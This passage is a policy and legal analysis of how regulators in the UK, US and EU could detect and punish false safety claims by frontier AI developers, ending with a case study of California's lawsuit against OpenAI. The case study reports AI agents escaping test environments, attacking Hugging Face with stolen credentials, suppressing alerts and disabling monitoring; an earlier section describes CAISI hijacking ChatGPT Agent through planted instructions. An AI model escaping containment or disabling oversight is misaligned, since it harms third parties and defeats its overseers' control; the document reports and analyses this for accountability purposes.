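The UK institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the science ministry that set it up. The AI Security Institute says its chief scientist and research director have led teams at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike the AI Office, it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay them above normal civil service rates.

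The institute's budget was £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year after that, until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations". On 24 October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That equals two years of the planned budget, but the article doesn't give the number of years it covers. In an early notice to suppliers, DSIT said it was considering a £19.5 million agreement to buy outside evaluations in fields including chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, but the notice did not commit it to buying anything.

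The institute has advertised priority access to the national computing resource for AI research, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Computing affects both the number of tests it can run and their results. In July the institute warned that lower-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cybersecurity, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a system in an hour may succeed in a week. If an agency can run only the one-hour test, the result may seem to support a developer's claim that the model lacks the ability.

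No statute gives the institute its role. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of DSIT, so ministers can change its work without asking Parliament. Its place in government may already have changed, since the AI minister's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), came from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The minister's plans did not include a power to demand models. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

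Events in autumn 2026 showed how easily the institute could lose access. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a letter in which the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as the end of a block by the Trump administration, although ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

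The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, AFP reports, and an EU official admitted that the same could happen again. Part of that wait came before the Commission's powers began in August. Those powers might not have prevented the delay, because the Commission could end up ordering a company to do something that American law forbids.

### CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the US Commerce Department that develops measurement methods. The department created its predecessor in 2023 and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. CAISI tests models under the institute's general research authority and agreements with developers, and no frontier AI statute lets it demand a model. A Commerce Secretary could therefore give it a different job without new legislation.

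Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in fiscal year 2024, much less than the UK institute receives. CAISI also gets help from elsewhere in government and from contractors. In 2024 its predecessor set up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, whose laboratories can handle classified work on subjects such as nuclear weapons. For biology, it hired SecureBio, which later joined FAR.AI's group in Europe, according to SecureBio (2026). When two governments rely on the same few specialists, agreement between their tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may miss the same problems.

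### American agencies that can sue or receive reports

The FTC has many more employees than the AI Office, but their work ranges from company mergers to telephone scams. Its chairman told Congress in 2025 that the agency had begun that fiscal year with about 1,300 staff and that he aimed to cut that to about 1,100. Its Office of Technology, created in 2023, advises the agency's lawyers on technical evidence. The FTC can also hire outside experts for a particular case, which may be enough to interpret a developer's logs, but it would have more difficulty running a large evaluation of its own.

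California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said in a February 2026 interview that he was "beefing up" his office's expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), which reported the interview, gives no headcount or budget for the programme. At the time, the Legislature was considering a bill that would have required the office to build such expertise. Like the FTC, the office can pay experts to analyse documents and testify in court.

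The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports through its cybersecurity centre. People who respond to network break-ins are well placed to understand a report of a cyberattack, but judging whether a model deceived its developer takes different skills. New York's Department of Financial Services has had a cybersecurity division since 2019 and examines the security of banks and insurers. Its new AI office can draw on that experience.

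### What the two institutes can publish or share

CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to publish unfavourable results about a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released their weights. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models.

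When only the developer holds a model, an agency's freedom to publish test results depends partly on its testing agreement with the developer. The British and American institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so the agreements can allow publication. The full agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may delay a finding or remove part of it. US law also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. This would protect details of a model's design, but a bare statement that a safeguard failed would be harder to call a trade secret.

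An enforcement agency may be able to get an institute's findings from the developer, without asking the institute. Institutes normally tell a developer what they have found so that it can fix the problem. The FTC or California's Attorney General could then demand the developer's copy with a subpoena, and the European Commission could do so with a request for information. A developer that knew this might ask the institute for an oral briefing instead of a written report.

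A simpler option is for an institute to send its results directly to an enforcement agency. This would make false statements much easier to catch, but developers might respond by refusing voluntary tests. The institutes would then learn less about dangerous models, which governments set them up to study. This matters much less if testing is compulsory, as it can be in the EU. Uuk reports that Virkkunen wants closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. If the Commission could use British evaluators, it would gain many of the people it lacks, though those evaluators could lose some of the developers' goodwill.

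### A test that contradicted OpenAI's engineers

In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. CAISI's team, which combined specialists in ordinary software security and in attacks on AI agents, found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first believed the product's other protections would stop anyone from exploiting the flaws.

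CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique called agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using during that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. Both organisations described the episode publicly that September.

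Their accounts give the success rate but not the number of attempts, so it is hard to say how precise the figure is. If CAISI had succeeded in five of ten attempts, for example, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%. But this uncertainty doesn't support the engineers' original view, because one success was enough to show that the flaws could be exploited.

The team probably succeeded because it had people who understood both kinds of attack. A lawyer with a subpoena could have obtained the engineers' assessment and found nothing wrong with it. CAISI could test the product only because OpenAI let it, and could not have ordered a repair. As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI had not made a false public statement in this case. Its engineers had made an honest mistake, and a company might repeat such a mistake in its safety documents if no outsider tested the product.

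### Comparison with nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has far more staff relative to what it regulates. Its budget request for fiscal year 2025 covered about 2,900 full-time staff, or about 31 for each of the country's 94 operating power reactors. The agency also oversees other users of radioactive material, such as hospitals, but even if only half its staff worked on power reactors, there would be about 15 per reactor. The number per company would be higher, because some companies run many reactors.

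The number of AI Office staff per company depends on how many companies make models with systemic risk. If there are 15, the office's safety unit has fewer than three people for each, and its two enforcement units together have fewer than five. With 40 more people, the two units would have about seven per company.

As of 2025, the nuclear agency's practice was also to station at least two resident inspectors at each of the country's 54 nuclear power plants. That is at least 108 people, more than the AI Office's two enforcement units combined. A resident inspector can walk into the control room and compare the operator's reports with the instrument readings. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do something similar, but only at the companies' invitation.

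An AI regulator might need fewer people than a nuclear regulator, because one evaluator can run thousands of automated tests from an office, whereas nuclear inspectors have to check pipes, pumps and welds in person. But nuclear regulators have had decades to write standards for machines that change slowly. AI evaluators are still inventing their methods, and a developer can release several new models in a year.

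The two bodies are also funded differently. American nuclear licence holders pay nearly all of their regulator's budget through fees. The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for supervision under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. Christoph notes that the team enforcing that law had more staff to draw on than the AI Office. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for model providers, so the AI Office has to compete for money from the EU's general budget to fund new posts.

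## Proving a statement false and setting the penalty

An official who finds that a developer's account doesn't match its records still needs a rule that makes the false account punishable. California and the European Union have both written such rules for frontier AI. California's covers a company's statements to anyone about catastrophic risk, while the EU's main rule covers a company's answers to the Commission's formal requests.

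### Which statements California forbids

Section 22757.12(e) of California's SB 53 bans statements by any frontier developer that are materially false or misleading, if they concern the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or the way it manages those risks. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about how they have implemented or complied with their frontier AI frameworks.

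The law doesn't define "statement" or limit it to the documents that developers must publish. A blog post, an interview or a letter to a senator could count, and so could a denial. In February, after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied. If the Attorney General proved a breach of the framework, he could argue that this denial was also a false statement about compliance.

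The subject of the statement limits the ban much more. A false claim that a chatbot never gives dangerous medical advice falls outside the ban, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so a false statement about how the military uses a model may fall outside the ban.

Many false claims about training would also go unpunished. Suppose a developer says it used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model when it used 1.2 × 10^26. A court might not accept that a claim about the size of a training run is a statement about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would do better to sue over the reports the company should have published, since it was above the threshold.

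Whether the ban covers the claim that a test environment is isolated depends on what the company was testing. If its framework treats cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk and lists isolation among the safeguards, the claim is about managing that risk. The same claim about a test of a customer-service feature probably isn't about managing a catastrophic risk.

### What counts as false, misleading or material

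A statement can be literally true and still mislead. "Our test environment has no direct connection to the internet" might be true even if models in that environment can reach the internet through a proxy server, but most readers would conclude that they can't.

Opinions are harder to prove false than statements of fact. A company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" has mainly made a claim about its own belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect to know. A California court might apply the same test to SB 53. If it did, an internal report from a week earlier showing the safeguards failing would be strong evidence against the company.

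SB 53 doesn't define "materially" either. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. In the law on false statements to the federal government, a statement is material if it could naturally influence an official decision. A court applying SB 53 would first have to decide whose judgement matters. If a company claims its filter fails 0.1% of the time and the true rate is 1%, the difference might mean little to most of the public, but it could easily change a state official's decision to ask more questions. The Legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should inform both the government and the public, which supports treating a misstatement as material if it would matter to either. A difference between 0.1% and 0.12% would probably be immaterial to both.

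The statement also has to be false when the company makes it. If a company truthfully said in January that its tests were isolated, and opened a route to the internet in June, it has not lied. If it repeats the description in July, it has made a new, false statement. It is less clear whether leaving the January page online counts as making the statement again. If the description is in the company's framework, the Attorney General can avoid this problem by suing the company for not following the framework.

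### The good-faith exception

SB 53 excuses a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that tested its network carefully but missed a previously unknown flaw should be protected. A press officer who believes that staff review every alert, and announces this without asking them, has acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.

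SB 53 doesn't specify who has to prove that this exception applies. California courts usually put the burden on whoever relies on an exception, so the developer would probably have to show what it checked before it made the statement. This would help an Attorney General who has seen few of the developer's records, because the developer could use the defence only by producing some of them. If the developer argued that its lawyers had approved the wording, it would normally give up attorney–client privilege over their advice.

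A large company can make a false statement in good faith because its employees don't talk to each other. Suppose the staff on call see a suspicious alert on Monday, and on Wednesday a colleague who hasn't heard about it writes that the company has seen no sign of trouble. If a court considered only what the writer knew, the company would benefit from keeping its writers uninformed. The reasonableness requirement should prevent this, provided the court counts the company's own alerts among "the circumstances".

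A developer might also argue that the ban violates its right to free speech, especially when it applies to essays or interviews about the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 2002, in a case about Nike's public statements on working conditions in its suppliers' factories. It held that factual claims a company makes about its own operations to potential customers are commercial speech, which states can forbid if it is misleading. The US Supreme Court took up the case and then dismissed it without deciding the question. A developer would have a stronger case for full protection of a prediction about the future of AI than of a statement about network settings.

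### The $1 million penalty and the companies it misses

A separate section, California Business and Professions Code *§ 22757.15* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A large frontier developer faces the penalty for making a forbidden statement, failing to publish or send a compliant document, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework.

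The section has no rule for counting violations. If one false sentence appears in a framework, a system card and a letter to a legislator, the Attorney General could claim three violations, and the company could argue that repeating one mistake is a single violation. If the sentence described a safeguard that the framework promised and the company never applied, the Attorney General could add a violation for that failure. There is no daily penalty, so leaving a falsehood uncorrected for a year could increase the fine only if a judge decides that the delay makes the violation more severe.

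The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty section applies only to large ones. Size is based on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that grows quickly isn't subject to this penalty right away. A company with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 can't incur it for anything it says in 2027.

The gap may be deliberate, since the penalty section doesn't penalize small developers for any kind of violation, and the Legislature's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It could also be an oversight, since legislators divided developers into two classes only in the last amendments. The reason for the gap probably makes little difference, because courts rarely extend a penalty to someone the text doesn't name.

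California's Attorney General could probably still sue a small developer that broke the ban. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state sue under it over violations of other laws, and SB 53 preserves existing remedies. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. He could also ask a judge to order the developer to stop making the false statement, which SB 53's own penalty section doesn't provide for.

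### How the penalty shrank

An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum penalty at $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut it to $1 million in response to opponents, added the good-faith exception, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. As a result, a company with $300 million in revenue that made a careless but sincere false statement would face no penalty, instead of up to $10 million under the earlier version.

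New York cut its penalties by the same proportion. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version the governor agreed to allows $1 million and $3 million.

An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made some false statements a crime. That draft, from April 2024 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), required developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability. Developers that concluded they could had to certify this "under penalty of perjury" to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and explain the basis for their conclusion.

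Perjury is a felony in California, punishable by up to four years in custody, but a prosecutor must prove that the person knew the statement was false. The draft also set stricter conditions than SB 53 for excusing good-faith errors. The developer had to report its mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it met the bill's other safety requirements. SB 53 does not require a company to correct a false statement that was reasonable.

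Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties in August 2024, before the bill reached Newsom. Critics had warned that the clause could send start-up founders to prison. The committee's summary of the vetoed bill lists fines, damages and court orders. The largest fines were 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, they would have been $20 million and $60 million. These fines applied only when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a false statement that led to neither would not have triggered them.

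### Fines in the European Union

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. The law firm WSGR notes that an inaccurate answer can itself lead to a fine, so a provider can face the same maximum for misleading the Commission about its security as for having poor security.

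Article 101 covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information that a provider supplies in response to a formal request. It doesn't require the error to be material, though the fine must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the conduct. The word "incomplete" makes omissions easier to punish than in California. If the Commission asked for every case in which a model got around a control and the company left one out, officials would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but not that the list misled anyone. A company that searched its records carefully and still missed an incident should therefore escape a fine.

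This rule doesn't cover a false press release, because no official asked for it. The Commission can get around this by asking the company in a formal request whether the press release is accurate. If the company repeats the false claim in its reply, the Commission can fine it, and if the company withdraws the claim, officials learn that it was false.

Article 99 sets a lower maximum fine than Article 101 for misleading national authorities or the private bodies that certify some AI products. The maximum is 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, with a reduced limit for small companies. These fines normally concern AI systems, so they would apply if a company gave a national regulator a false answer about a tool for screening job applicants. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €200 million under Article 99 and €600 million under Article 101.

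### The company's right to answer

In California, a court decides whether a developer broke SB 53, so the company can challenge the evidence at trial before it owes anything. In the EU, the Commission both investigates the company and decides on the fine, so the rules require it to hear the company first.

The European Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Its implementing regulation limits the reply to 50 pages, excluding evidence in annexes, and lets the Commission ignore anything that arrives late. Three weeks is a short time to dispute a technical finding, though the provider can ask for an extension.

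Once the provider receives the findings, it has a right to see the evidence. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's confidential information removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they can't show it to the company's own staff. If an employee gave the Commission an internal memo, the company's lawyers might recognise the source. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs its importance to the defence.

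The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. The regulation doesn't set a fine for a false reply, and it is doubtful that Article 101 does. But if a false reply persuades the Commission to close the case, the Commission can reopen it. A provider that loses can appeal to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### How long an agency has

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. A request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The Commission can't go beyond ten years in total, not counting time spent in the EU courts.

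If a provider gave a false answer on 15 September 2026, the Commission would normally have until 15 September 2031 to impose a fine. If it sent a further request in the same investigation on 1 March 2030, the period would run until 1 March 2035, and no later request could extend it past 15 September 2036. An invitation to a dialogue would also restart the five-year period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

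California's Attorney General may have much less time. SB 53 sets no limitation period, and California's general rule gives the state one year to sue for a penalty created by statute. A court might start the year when the state discovered the falsehood, or treat the violation as continuing, but a cautious lawyer would count from the day of the statement. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, so any claim that the card was misleading could expire in early February 2027.

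SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so the evidence could still exist four years after the right to sue expires. The Unfair Competition Law gives the state four years to sue, even when its claim is based on a violation of a law with a shorter deadline. Federal prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most crimes, including false statements.

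### Other laws that punish false statements

New York's ban on false statements closely follows California's and will apply from 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar ban and the same maximum penalties as New York. A large developer that publishes one false safety claim nationwide could therefore break three state laws and face combined penalties of up to $3 million for a first violation of each.

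Consumer-protection law can lead to far larger sums, even though each penalty is smaller. The Unfair Competition Law covers any practice likely to deceive the public, and the state needn't prove that the company meant to deceive. SB 53's good-faith exception doesn't apply to such claims. In its suit against OpenAI, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. Florida is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida has also sued Sam Altman personally (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), whereas SB 53's penalty applies only to the developer.

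The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted each misleading document or communication separately. If a court found that a false safety claim had deceived 20,000 Californian customers and counted each of them, the maximum would be $50 million. The count would be much lower if the claim appeared in a technical report that few customers read. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

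Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, even when the speaker is not under oath. The statement must be material, and the speaker must have acted "knowingly and willfully". The law also covers voluntary statements, so a company that deliberately misled CAISI about a safeguard during voluntary testing could face prosecution.

The crime would not normally cover a false report to California's Office of Emergency Services, because that is a state agency. A statement to Congress counts if it is part of an investigation or review under a committee's authority, which may exclude a reply to a letter from members of the minority party. Prosecutors also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the statement was false, which is hard when the engineer who knew the truth didn't write it.

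| Law | False statements covered | State of mind | Maximum | Who can bring the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, compliance with the framework | Honest and reasonable mistakes excused | $1 million per violation; large developers only | California's Attorney General |
| New York, from 2027, and Illinois | Similar to California | Similar to California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state's Attorney General |
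| California Unfair Competition Law | Anything in business likely to deceive the public | Intent not needed | $2,500 per violation | The Attorney General and some local prosecutors |
| EU Article 101 | Answers to the Commission's formal requests about models | Intentional or negligent | 3% of turnover or €15 million | European Commission |
| EU Article 99 | Answers to requests from national authorities or certifying bodies | Affects the size of the fine | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | National authorities or courts |
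| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Statements to the federal government | Knowing and willful | Five years in prison; fines of $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss if higher | Federal prosecutors |

### Whether the fines would deter a false statement

Nobody is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, or a fine under Article 101, which the Commission could first use in August. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI doesn't cite SB 53. Companies therefore have no known penalties from which to estimate their chance of a fine.

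They can still work out how high that chance would have to be. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth if the probability of a fine, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of honesty. Suppose a developer has turnover of €20 billion, which makes its maximum EU fine €600 million, and admitting that a safeguard doesn't work would delay a product at a cost of €50 million. Lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of a full fine passes 50 ÷ 600, or about 8%.

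To impose the maximum fine, the Commission has to discover the falsehood, prove it, and then choose the maximum. If the chances of these steps were 30%, 50% and 50%, the overall chance would be 7.5%, just too low to deter the company. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a fine of €60 million would deter the company only if its probability exceeded 83%. Delay also weakens the threat. If the company paid the full fine four years later and discounted future money at 10% a year, it would value the fine at about €410 million today, and the probability needed to deter it would rise to 12%.

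Under SB 53, even certain punishment would not deter a developer that saves $50 million by lying, because it would pay at most $1 million for the violation and keep $49 million. The Attorney General would have to prove at least 50 violations to cancel that gain, or at least five under the original $10 million maximum. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The penalty could deter a lie that saves very little, such as one told to avoid the paperwork for a quarterly summary.

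### Reputation and market pressure

A defender of low fines would reply that a company caught lying loses much more than the fine. In the example, a company that expects a one-in-five chance of being caught is deterred only if being caught would cost it more than $250 million. The penalty is $1 million, so lost customers, lost investment and other lawsuits would have to cost it more than $249 million. If the chance were one in twenty, they would have to cost it more than $999 million.

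A 1% fall in the value of a $100 billion company is a loss of $1 billion. AI companies have a strong reason to keep investors' trust because they need so much outside money. Venture investors put $366 billion into California's AI industry in 2026, according to an August study cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company lists its shares, as Anthropic has applied to do, investors who lose money because of a material falsehood in its prospectus can sue without proving that the company intended it.

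A finding that a company lied could also help other plaintiffs, because a court may bar the company from contesting a point it has already lost. At least eight other states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT in November, according to the Associated Press. But their complaints concern harm to users, so a finding about a test environment might not help them much.

Investors and customers punish a false safety claim only if they think it affects them. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether its own data are safe, but perhaps much less about whether the developer's test network had a hidden route to the internet. Investors may prefer a company that avoids a €50 million delay, as long as nobody finds out. Market pressure, like a fine, works only if someone discovers the falsehood, so it can't make up for the weak powers of the agencies that would have to find it.

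California's legislators had doubts about relying on reputation. They found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. The committee's analysis cites a comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, after publicly denying the link for more than four decades.

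## A case from start to finish: California and OpenAI, July to November 2026

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. It was the first lawsuit of its kind by a US state, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued without most of the records he wanted, even though he had subpoena power and OpenAI had already publicly acknowledged the attack.

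Much of the state's case consists of allegations it has yet to prove, and some consists of OpenAI's own admissions. No court has made a finding. The only independent findings come from the METR and Redwood Research investigation, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### The attack and the first disclosures

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. In its complaint, the state counts roughly 17,600 hostile actions over about two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), which the site labels AI-assisted. The state's other figures, about 1,200 agents on a shared message board and 700 in the attack, match METR's findings.

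Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and told the public the next day, ten days after the attack began. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's notice described an "unprecedented cyber incident" in which the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

The date OpenAI discovered the problem is in dispute. According to the complaint from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state treats this as evidence of poor monitoring. An earlier date would also hurt OpenAI, because it would mean the company knew and let the tests continue. Axios reported an alert on 27 June that staff reviewed without stopping the evaluation, which points to an earlier date.

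The choice of date would also affect when the 15-day deadline for any report under SB 53 fell. Counting from 20 July gives 4 August, but counting from the alert gives 12 July, when the attack was still going on. The deadline applies only if the escape was a critical safety incident, which is doubtful because it injured nobody.

After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an NPR report republished by KPBS. This may be the most damaging admission so far, because it suggests that people inside the company had identified the gap. That makes it harder to say the lapse was a surprise.

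OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on agents, the Los Angeles Times reported. The promises won't help the state much, because California's Evidence Code generally bars a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove fault. But OpenAI also described the attack as evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". The state could present that phrase as a concession that OpenAI lacked proper safeguards in July. OpenAI would presumably answer that it was describing a danger to the whole industry.

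### The investigation and the subpoena

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes his statement that developers have a responsibility "to ensure that they do not perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", including while they test and develop models. Bonta was therefore investigating what OpenAI had done as well as what it had said, which helps to explain the lawsuit he later chose.

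During the same period, OpenAI was disclosing more to the public. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, it announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, and the pause ended on 1 October. On the day of the subpoena, it said in a published update that it had sent incident notices to 100 third parties. Duball reports that OpenAI sent these where a model had bypassed someone's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

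Around then, OpenAI also fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed being the company's contact for METR and Redwood during the reviews of the attack, according to Duball, citing a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. KPBS reported that the state separately alleges OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, but it isn't clear whether the allegation refers to these dismissals.

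California's whistleblower rules probably wouldn't protect an employee who took such information to an outside evaluator, because they don't list private researchers among the people an employee may tell. The employee would have had much better protection taking the same documents to Bonta's office. Bonta can also subpoena former employees, even if they signed confidentiality agreements.

### What the state says it received

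OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said after the subpoena that the company looked forward to continuing to work with Bonta's office and would provide information, according to IBTimes UK. Forty-seven days later the state alleged that OpenAI had "failed to substantially comply". It described the response as:

- publicly available information;
- "self-serving blog posts";
- redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, with high-level descriptions of selected security incidents.

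OpenAI had written all of this for people outside the company. The external communications may well be some of its 100 notices to third parties, though the complaint's introduction doesn't identify them. From these documents, an official could learn which incidents OpenAI had chosen to describe and how. She could not test the claim that an environment was isolated, because she would have no network settings, connection records or alert logs.

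The complaint refers to subpoenas in the plural, although Bonta has publicly announced only one. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the allegation as repeated obstruction of state investigations. OpenAI says it has been transparent with Bonta's office and has answered its requests, according to TRT Haber. Pusateri also said the company had engaged "constructively" and would continue to.

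Both accounts could be true, since a company can attend every meeting, answer some questions and still withhold most of the documents. Forty-seven days is also a short time to comply with a large subpoena, because companies usually negotiate its scope and then hand over documents in batches. A judge could settle the matter by comparing the subpoena's requests with what OpenAI supplied, but none has done so yet.

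### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents over 80 times during testing. KPBS reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

The public knows of this admission only through the state. OpenAI didn't dispute the number in the replies quoted by the Associated Press, KPBS and CBS News. The state can probably use the admission in court, because California's hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. OpenAI might try to exclude it if the company gave the number during settlement talks.

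The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the state hasn't published a definition of losing control. A single incident might be an agent exceeding its permissions in a closed test without doing damage, or the whole Hugging Face attack, in which 700 agents took part. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, although losing control of an agent need not involve a cyberattack.

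The 100 notices can't be used to confirm or contradict the figure either, because 100 is the number of recipients, and one escape can affect dozens of websites or none.

The state has the total number of incidents but no list of them. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Without the dates and details, Bonta can't tell which of OpenAI's assurances each incident contradicts, or whether OpenAI should have reported any of them under SB 53.

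### The statements California calls misleading

The complaint's introduction paraphrases several assurances that OpenAI gave to its customers and the public. The state offers different evidence against each.

| Assurance, as the state describes it | Evidence against it | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face | The late discovery is OpenAI's own account; the missed signs are an allegation, which Axios' reporting supports |
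| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | It lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework; in October it reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | The breach of the framework is an allegation; the October report is an admission |
| Its test environments, or sandboxes, were strong enough to contain the models | The July escape, similar attacks found since, and more than 80 losses of control | OpenAI admits the escape and METR's findings support it; the total is an admission that the state reports |
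| OpenAI applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately removed or omitted protections while training and experimenting | An admission for the July test, which OpenAI ran without its cyber filters; otherwise an allegation |

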